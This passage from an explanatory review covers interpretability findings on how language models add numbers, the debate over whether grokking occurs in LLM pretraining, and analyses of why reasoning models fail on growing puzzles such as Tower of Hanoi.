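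The researchers drew up the list of rules by inspection and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with what the rule predicts. The 91 per cent figure is therefore less impressive, because a neuron whose activity follows a smooth wave could match a rule about ranges without being active only within a range. The experiments that switch neurons off are better evidence.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a third way of adding, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Together they can identify the answer. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. *Close enough?* (2026), which reviews earlier work on arithmetic errors, describes a similar split that Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic. In that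 model, the MLPs mainly used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while attention used fast waves to calculate remainders.

### Are these three different methods?

The three accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 is a narrow rule in Nikankin and colleagues' account, part of the period-10 circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, and part of the last-digit path in Lindsey's. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 may be responding to the peak of a long-period wave, which would make it part of the estimate of the result's size.

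The small networks would also look like a bag of rules if one examined only single neurons. Each of the 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network follows one wave and gives a poor answer by itself, and the exact result appears only when their outputs are added together. So finding many weak, specialised neurons doesn't show that a model lacks an algorithm.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found both levels of description in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. There, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP, perform most of that layer's computation for addition. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and another when two even numbers are added. Others are active at every fifth, tenth or twentieth value of the sum. The vectors that neurons with the same period add to the residual stream sum to a vector that points to the right position on the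 circle for that period.

Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even sums moved some of the probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it. The extra frequencies in the table for 8 + 6 also lower the scores of numbers close to the right answer.

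This study also comes closer to establishing the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not, in which the Clock multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals. When the model adds hours to a time of day, one neuron gets its first signal if the time is a multiple of five and its second if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. But for plain sums such as 6 + 8, both signals depend on both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues don't show that the products follow the trigonometric formulas.

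Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method they found an algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues reserve that word for a method that works on every problem, as column addition does. Large models don't meet that standard. Llama3-8B had no fewer relevant rules for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but on average those rules supported the right answer slightly less. Small networks, by contrast, can reach perfect accuracy on every possible pair of inputs.

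The accounts also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, which the helix fits less well, and found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. According to Beckmann and Queloz, general principles and simple heuristics often coexist in the same language model, and arithmetic seems to be such a case.

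### Weekdays and months

Days of the week and months of the year wrap around, so calculating with them is the closest match to the small networks' task. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange both in circles. This suggested that a model might find the month six months after August by moving halfway round the circle.

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. When adding up to one full cycle, the model got 82 per cent of the month problems right, 92 per cent of the weekday problems and 97 per cent of the hour problems. When it added six months to August, it represented the months in a circle at the word "August", as expected. It combined "six" and "August" at the last token in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably detect a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

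Patching showed that the model instead represents the ordinary sum in questions about months. The researchers ran the model on "6+8=", copied the part of its state that represents the sum, and inserted it into a question about months. The model answered February, the month that 14 corresponds to. In the middle layers, patching produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. When the researchers copied the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114. Over 60 per cent of these patches gave the predicted number, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none gave a month.

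True modular addition would treat 3 and 15 as the same from the start, since both stand for March. In Llama, they were still distinct at this point and produced different numbers after patching. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, Llama had still computed the right sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases, but then failed to convert it into a month. It used the same 28 neurons and the same circles of period 2, 5 and 10 as for ordinary addition.

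Llama-3.1-8B therefore does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't use the circle to add. It couldn't even solve problems that explicitly asked for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. A researcher who knew how small networks do modular addition and saw only the circles would have wrongly inferred that Llama adds the same way. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may do this differently.

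### Where the periods come from

In a small network, the task sets the modulus and the starting weights largely decide which frequencies the network uses, but large models repeatedly develop periods of 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with these periods in the number vectors of GPT-2, Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and in several language models that aren't transformers. It also found them in GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign each word a vector.

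The same waves appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 49 or 103. A wave with period 10 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about last digits.

Fu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a simple classifier has to read a number's remainder after division, such as its last digit, from the number's vector. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but the classifier could only guess the last digit from the LSTM's vectors. With the transformer's vectors, it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers also proved that the classifier needs the waves to succeed, but that the waves alone are not enough.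 The LSTM's vectors did differ by last digit, but much larger, unrelated differences obscured this.

Large models pass the stricter test. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the classifier read remainders under division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The circular representation thus extends to models far larger than those Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. But a classifier can't show what a model does with this information, so the evidence for a shared procedure still comes from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

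To find out what the model needs from its training text, Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. It also did much worse when they swapped numbers between texts or limited each passage to one or two numbers. A transformer apparently learns usable remainders from the words and other numbers around a number, without any training on modular addition.

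The tokeniser also matters. Llama 3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into several tokens. If it adds 1,742 and 2,615, the last three digits of the answer are (742 + 615) modulo 1,000, or 357. Adding long numbers therefore involves a modular sum much like the one in the small networks, with a modulus set by the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues found circular representations in networks they trained from scratch on such sums. When every number fitted into one token, the result depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

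Other models divide numbers differently. Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit, so, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, it needs further steps to put the digits together. *Close enough?* describes work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Long sums also require carrying, unlike modular addition. *Close enough?* cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which errors on ten-digit sums were typically off by one, because noise pushed an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

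## Does grokking occur when large language models are trained?

Nobody has shown that large language models grok in the original sense during pretraining. Two studies report that some abilities improve only after the model has fitted related text. Both results depend on new definitions of fitting and generalising, and the delays have simpler explanations. Long plateaus followed by sudden jumps in performance occur in reinforcement learning, but without the memorisation that makes grokking surprising.

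### The original finding

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables such as division modulo 97. In that table, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 entries.

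The network got almost all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the other half of the entries, which it had not seen, its accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps, or roughly 110,000 passes over the training data in batches of 512. The loss on the unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which practitioners normally take as a sign to stop training, and then began to fall again.

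The delay before the network generalised depended strongly on the amount of data. When the network was trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on unseen entries lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones. On some harder tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised the entries it was trained on, even when it was given 95 per cent of them.

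### Why the general solution wins late

The leading explanation comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. It starts from what training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights with strength α. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights. If two circuits fit the training data with equal confidence, the total loss is lower for the one with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

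A memorising circuit must store every example, so it needs more weight as the dataset grows, while a general rule needs the same amount however many examples it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that memorising takes 1 unit of weight per example and the rule takes 500 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight than the rule for 200 examples, but more for 4,000. In the larger case, the network may still memorise first because that is quicker to learn, and weight decay then slowly moves it to the rule.

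Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and let training adjust the strength of each. Test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell at once when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. It implies that the two solutions should be equally efficient at a critical dataset size (500 examples in the invented case). A network that has grokked should therefore lose its general solution if training continues on a much smaller dataset, and the researchers observed this "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they found "semi-grokking", a late rise to only partial accuracy (83 per cent in one example).

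These predictions are good evidence for the theory, but the theory doesn't cover every case. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, whereas the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a simple mathematical model, where the delay also depends on the starting weights and on the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions.

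In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on non-algorithmic data (images, language and molecules) and removed it from algorithmic tasks. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Grokking therefore depends partly on the training set-up, so seeing it in a small network is weak evidence that it will appear under a different set-up.

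### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues found gradual progress that the accuracy curve doesn't show. They used two measures based on the five frequencies that their network ended up using to add numbers by rotation. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only those frequencies are kept in its output. "Excluded loss" is its loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much it relies on memorisation.

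| Training passes | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorisation | training loss falls, and the network doesn't yet use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, while training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | the weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops |

The general circuit forms well before test accuracy jumps. Accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit.

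Swaroop found that much of the algorithm can be present even in a network that never generalises. Networks trained on data with 30 per cent of the labels corrupted scored 0.4 per cent on unseen sums. When Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with clean waves that had the same main frequency and phases, the networks scored 95.8 per cent. Applying the same procedure to random weights did not produce this result.

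Both methods require a researcher to know the algorithm the model ends up learning. Nanda and colleagues could not have computed restricted loss before they knew which frequencies mattered. They also say that their measures don't predict when a jump will come. For most skills of a large language model, nobody has a comparable description of the algorithm.

### What is different in pretraining

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier online account of the modular-addition work, attributes grokking to the combination of a skill that networks acquire suddenly, regularisation and limited data. In one example, a small transformer learned to add five-digit numbers, for which there are ten billion possible pairs. It grokked the task when trained on 700 examples, a number found by trial and error. When every training example was new, the loss still fell suddenly, but it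 fell on seen and unseen problems at the same time.

The range of conditions that produce grokking can be narrow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race between memorising and generalising, and reports that the range of model sizes that consistently grok shrinks as the modulus grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs.

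Pretraining usually makes about one pass over the text. A model can't have memorised a passage it hasn't seen, so its loss on each new batch measures generalisation, except where text is duplicated. Pretraining also has no natural division into training and test questions, because developers train the model to predict the next token and then test it on mathematics or code. The model learns thousands of skills at once, so delayed generalisation in one of them would hardly show in the total loss.

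The online account suggests that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small jumps. Some jumps are well documented. For example, language models learn to continue a repeated sequence within a short stretch of training, when they form attention heads that find the earlier copy. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which attention patterns that follow syntax appear abruptly, just before a drop in loss. But a sudden gain counts as grokking only if it follows a long period in which the model has fitted its training examples and still fails on new ones.

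Repeating data many times would bring pretraining closer to the conditions in which grokking was first observed. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a study of data reuse in language models, found that when data was repeated, performance sometimes fell at first and then rose again. The paper calls the pattern "reminiscent of grokking" and leaves open whether the cause is the same.

### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

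Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, made the most direct attempt to find grokking in a model of practical size. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They tested the checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

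Li and colleagues took 10,000 passages of training text for each subject. They counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold for each subject so that 20 to 25 per cent of the passages qualified by the end.

To measure generalisation, the researchers lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They counted a question as solved from the earliest checkpoint after which the model made at most one error on it. They focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently.

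Li and colleagues write that grokking of most data at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining", but they report "local grokking". They grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it solved them, then paired passage groups with question groups of similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. Across whole subjects, the model had memorised many more passages when its mathematics and code scores began to rise than when its common sense and chemistry scores did.

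The sharpness of these jumps is weak evidence of grokking, because the sorting creates it. When questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model starts to answer them reliably, each group's accuracy must jump at that checkpoint, even if accuracy on the full benchmark rises smoothly. The delay between the loss levelling off and the jump is more interesting, because the sorting doesn't guarantee it.

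But the word "memorised" is misleading here. In a check on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, and at 1.5, about 22 per cent. A model that had memorised a passage would give most of its tokens a probability close to 100 per cent. The method therefore selects passages that the model predicts relatively well and no longer improves on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may settle before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might call this generalisation.

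### How the routing changes

In the same study, the researchers also looked for a change inside the model that might explain the late gains. For each passage, they listed the most heavily used experts in each layer, which gives a "pathway" through the network. They then counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn one passage's pathway into another's.

After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the passages' pathways became more alike. This change was greatest in the early layers, while pathways in the last layer became less alike. Pathways for mathematics and code did not steadily converge, so the trend wasn't a general drift towards the same experts. A second measure showed that the choice of experts also became smoother from one layer to the next.

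Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance between pathways and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness. Training loss had a weaker and inconsistent correlation with accuracy. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. The researchers did not alter the routing to see whether accuracy changed.

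The result shows that a model can keep reorganising its computation while its loss on particular passages is flat, which resembles the hidden progress during training on modular addition. However, it is not evidence that a general circuit replaced a memorising one.

### Grammar in small language models

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) kept closer to the original design by testing one skill on both seen and unseen examples. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. They tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per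 cent.

For each pair, they picked the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either version occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

Accuracy reached 80 per cent on exposed pairs before it did on unexposed ones in five types of grammatical contrast. In the 60-million-parameter model, the lag was between 100 and 900 steps, depending on the contrast and the run. The order was generally the same in the two other model sizes. To check whether chance could explain the lag, the researchers randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. In most runs, few of these divisions produced a lag that long.

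During the lag, the model also became much better at predicting the grammatical phrases among the unexposed pairs. A few attention heads began to attend more strongly from the word that must agree to the word that determines its form, such as from "sketch" back to "this".

The five contrasts are a selected sample, so the results can't show how common such lags are. BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs. The researchers dropped those that the models learned too early or never learned, and those for which they could not extract enough suitable phrases, which left six. They then removed one from the main analysis because it showed no lag. They report each of these steps.

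Word frequency is a bigger problem. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens of web text tend to contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model presumably learns to use common words first. That could produce the lag even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference. The random divisions don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A better control would match exposed and unexposed pairs by the frequency of their words. The definition also counts a pair as exposed if its phrase first occurs near the end of the 2,000 steps, perhaps after the model has learned the contrast.

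### Is it the same phenomenon?

The table compares what each experiment measured.

| | Modular division | OLMoE | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | nearly all training answers correct | low, stable loss on a passage | 80% correct on exposed pairs |
| Generalised | nearly all unseen answers correct | benchmark answers stay correct after fine-tuning | 80% correct on unexposed pairs |
| Same task for both? | yes | no | yes |
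| Passes over the data | about 110,000 | about one | about one |

Li and colleagues defend their definition of grokking by arguing that comparing training and test loss makes little sense for a language model, because its loss depends on matching exact tokens while benchmarks reward a correct answer in any wording. In their view, a benchmark gain long after the loss has settled still fits the original idea. They also found similar routing trends with other thresholds and in a model of 55 million parameters, but these checks did not test the delay between loss and accuracy.

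Muckatira and colleagues object that fine-tuning every checkpoint makes it unclear whether the gains come from pretraining alone, and that this study has no validation split to separate fitting from generalising. Results from the 55-million-parameter model partly address the first objection, because its benchmark scores tracked the routing measures without fine-tuning. The second is harder to answer, because predicting a mathematical web page and solving a mathematics problem are different tasks, and a model may need more training for the harder one.

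Muckatira and colleagues call their own result only an "analogue" of grokking and contrast its short lag with the long gap in the original experiments. Their unexposed pairs may still involve grammatical rules that appear in many other sentences the model was trained on.

Both studies found a lag, but neither found a model that memorised its examples and later switched to a general rule. Neither tested the efficiency theory's predictions, such as a critical amount of data or the loss of a skill after further training on fewer examples. A stronger experiment would mix a controlled set of problems into ordinary pretraining text, repeat some of them many times, hold out others, and vary the number of repetitions and the weight decay.

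Grokking is easier to find under a looser definition. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a late, sudden fall in test error in a linear network that can't memorise its training data. The paper suggests that the term may now cover several mechanisms that produce similar behaviour.

### Jumps in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

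When language models are fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the learning that generalises seems to come before memorisation, whereas in grokking it shows only long afterwards. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* reports that a fine-tuned model's test performance closely follows its accuracy on training problems before it starts to reproduce their solutions word for word. Fine-tuning might otherwise seem a more likely place for grokking, since developers often repeat a small dataset several times.

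Reinforcement learning produces learning curves that look more like grokking. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on program-writing puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls, and the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron on another set of puzzles. In each case, the share of programs that passed every test stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. On one set of puzzles, performance collapsed when training continued.

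These curves show success on the training problems themselves. In the original experiment, training accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the plateau, but here it stays low. The model has not yet found a way to solve the training problems, so the jump doesn't mark a change from memorising to generalising.

Steady improvement can produce such a jump. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves about one problem in a million. At 95 per cent accuracy per step it solves 36 per cent of problems, and at 99 per cent it solves 82 per cent. A reward that depends only on the final answer therefore barely rises during the early progress.

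*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a result of this kind for training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. While the model can't yet solve the longer ones, its few rewards on them come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Meanwhile, training on the shorter problems keeps improving its internal features, even after it solves those problems reliably, until it can start to solve the longer ones. As in modular addition, the model improves while its performance curve stays flat, but here it has no memorised solution to discard.

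## Do failures on puzzles of growing size show a limit of reasoning?

Failures on puzzles of growing size show that models can carry out an exact procedure for only so long before making a mistake, which is a narrower problem than a limit of reasoning. In the experiments considered here, large models attempt synthetic tasks themselves, usually with written reasoning, and researchers disagree about what else can be inferred from the scores. The failures are real and persist in newer models. But the size at which a model fails depends on the puzzle, the output format and even the kind of items involved, and AI systems have meanwhile solved famous open problems in mathematics.

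### Multiplication and logic grids in 2023

The dispute goes back to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks of adjustable size. The models had to multiply whole numbers, solve logic grids (working out from clues who lives in which house and with which pet), and pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two that were next to each other. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

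The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. A much longer training run, which cost $50,000, produced no grokking. The model did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared in training. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed written steps with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues concluded that such models match remembered pieces of calculations instead of applying a general rule.

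That is good evidence about those models, but the sizes at which they failed were not a lasting limit. In the filler-token experiments described earlier, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent of four-digit products right without writing out any steps.

*Faith and Fate* also contains a theorem about how errors accumulate. Suppose a calculation repeats one step many times. The model gets a step wrong with probability ε, and once it has a wrong value, it returns to the right one with probability at most c. The probability s of having the right value after n steps then obeys

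s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s(n − 1) + c.

As n grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). If the model never recovers from an error, c is zero and the probability of success shrinks exponentially towards zero. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a recovery rate of 0.9 per cent, the bound levels off at 90 per cent.

Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is much rarer than error, because a wrong value seldom leads back to the right one by accident. This assumption suits a model that never checks its work, but reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, often check theirs. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step calculation, they recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026). On LogiQA2, a test of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often.

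### Four puzzles from Apple

In June 2025, a group at Apple turned to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping into a single gap, without moving backwards.
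- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, made the same comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and also tested o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

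On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy collapsed to about zero for both.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, with most of their token budget unused. On Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

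### How a small error rate produces a collapse

To move a tower of n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2^n − 1.

If a model gets each move wrong independently with the same small probability p, it completes the puzzle with probability (1 − p)^(2^n − 1). The table gives this probability in per cent for three values of p.

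| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01 | 1.7 | 66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 3.8 |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per move, the chance falls from 60 per cent for nine disks to 36 for ten, 13 for eleven and less than 2 for twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden breakdown, but the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. A model with a tenth of the error rate shows the same drop about three disks later.

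A sudden collapse therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results. With reasoning turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. To complete that puzzle's 31 moves in 95 per cent of attempts, it would need an error rate of at most 0.17 per cent per move, and at that rate it should solve eight disks about 66 per cent of the time. In fact, almost all the solutions it tried in its reasoning for eight or more disks were wrong.

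The position of the first mistake supports the same conclusion. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles. So either each move becomes harder as the puzzle grows, perhaps because there are more disks to track, or the model changes its method.

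### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the failures on the experiment's design. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection, that Apple had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, was plainly right, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

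The revised version of the Apple paper covers only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. This restriction changed the findings little, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Claude typically went wrong after about four crossings. Accumulated slips probably don't explain such an early failure, since Claude can make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web, so the models had little chance to learn them.

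Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room for their output. A move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 or 13 disks at most. In one replication, a model broke off its answer, writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and made their mistakes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below the limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much they can write. Such a misjudgment could explain why a list stops early, but it hardly explains an illegal move at step 40.

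Other critics suggested that random sampling of tokens ruins long lists of moves. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token. The model solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 per cent under normal sampling. This makes random sampling an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model can give the highest probability to a wrong move.

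In the most interesting test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software.

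Both sides largely agree that the models could state the procedure but couldn't carry it out for long. They disagree about which of these abilities counts as reasoning. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach reports the software engineer Sean Goedecke's view that the puzzles demand computer-like rule-following more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics problems need.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, defended the Apple paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He admits that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but answers that people invented computers for exactly such jobs. That is a fair standard for judging a product, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason, because by the same standard the people who fail with eight disks couldn't reason either.

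### Where the mistakes come from

Apple's hint with the algorithm may not have helped because models already know the method and fail in carrying it out. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a simple rule for choosing the disk. When the number of the move is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, shows which disk to move, counted from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the disks in random order, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

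Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. This gives the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and the ordinary gamma function. For q = 2 the formula shortens to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

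With an invented noise rate of r = 0.00001, this short version of the new formula gives an accuracy of more than 99.9 per cent at 100 moves, 67 per cent at 300 and 10 per cent at 1,000. A constant error rate that also gave 67 per cent at 300 moves would give 88 per cent at 100 and 26 per cent at 1,000. Accuracy under the new formula stays high for longer and then drops more steeply.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks tested, including multiplication and the list problem from *Faith and Fate*. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model changes its method with the length of the numbers. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again.

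A two-parameter curve that fits the data well is only modest evidence that attention causes the errors, since other causes could produce a similar curve. Raju and Netrapalli offer more convincing evidence from a practical test. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, which marks each digit with its place. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, so many of the errors probably come from trouble finding the right digit.

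Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, located the mistakes more precisely. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt containing only the current position. In this setup, o4-mini's error rate on Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks was at most 8 per cent at every step.

Voting can make a 4,095-move solution reliable even if the model sometimes gets single moves wrong. Suppose a program asks the model for the same move repeatedly until one answer is five votes ahead. If the model is wrong 8 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong answer wins for at most about one move in 200,000, because (0.92/0.08)^5 is about 200,000. The full list is then right about 98 per cent of the time. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a similar scheme on Tower of Hanoi in 2025, with what Pushkin and Abbé call impressive results.

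In Checker Jumping, by contrast, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right almost every time, but on large boards they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If 60 per cent of the answers give the same wrong move and the rest give the right one, the right move gets five votes ahead first only 12 per cent of the time.

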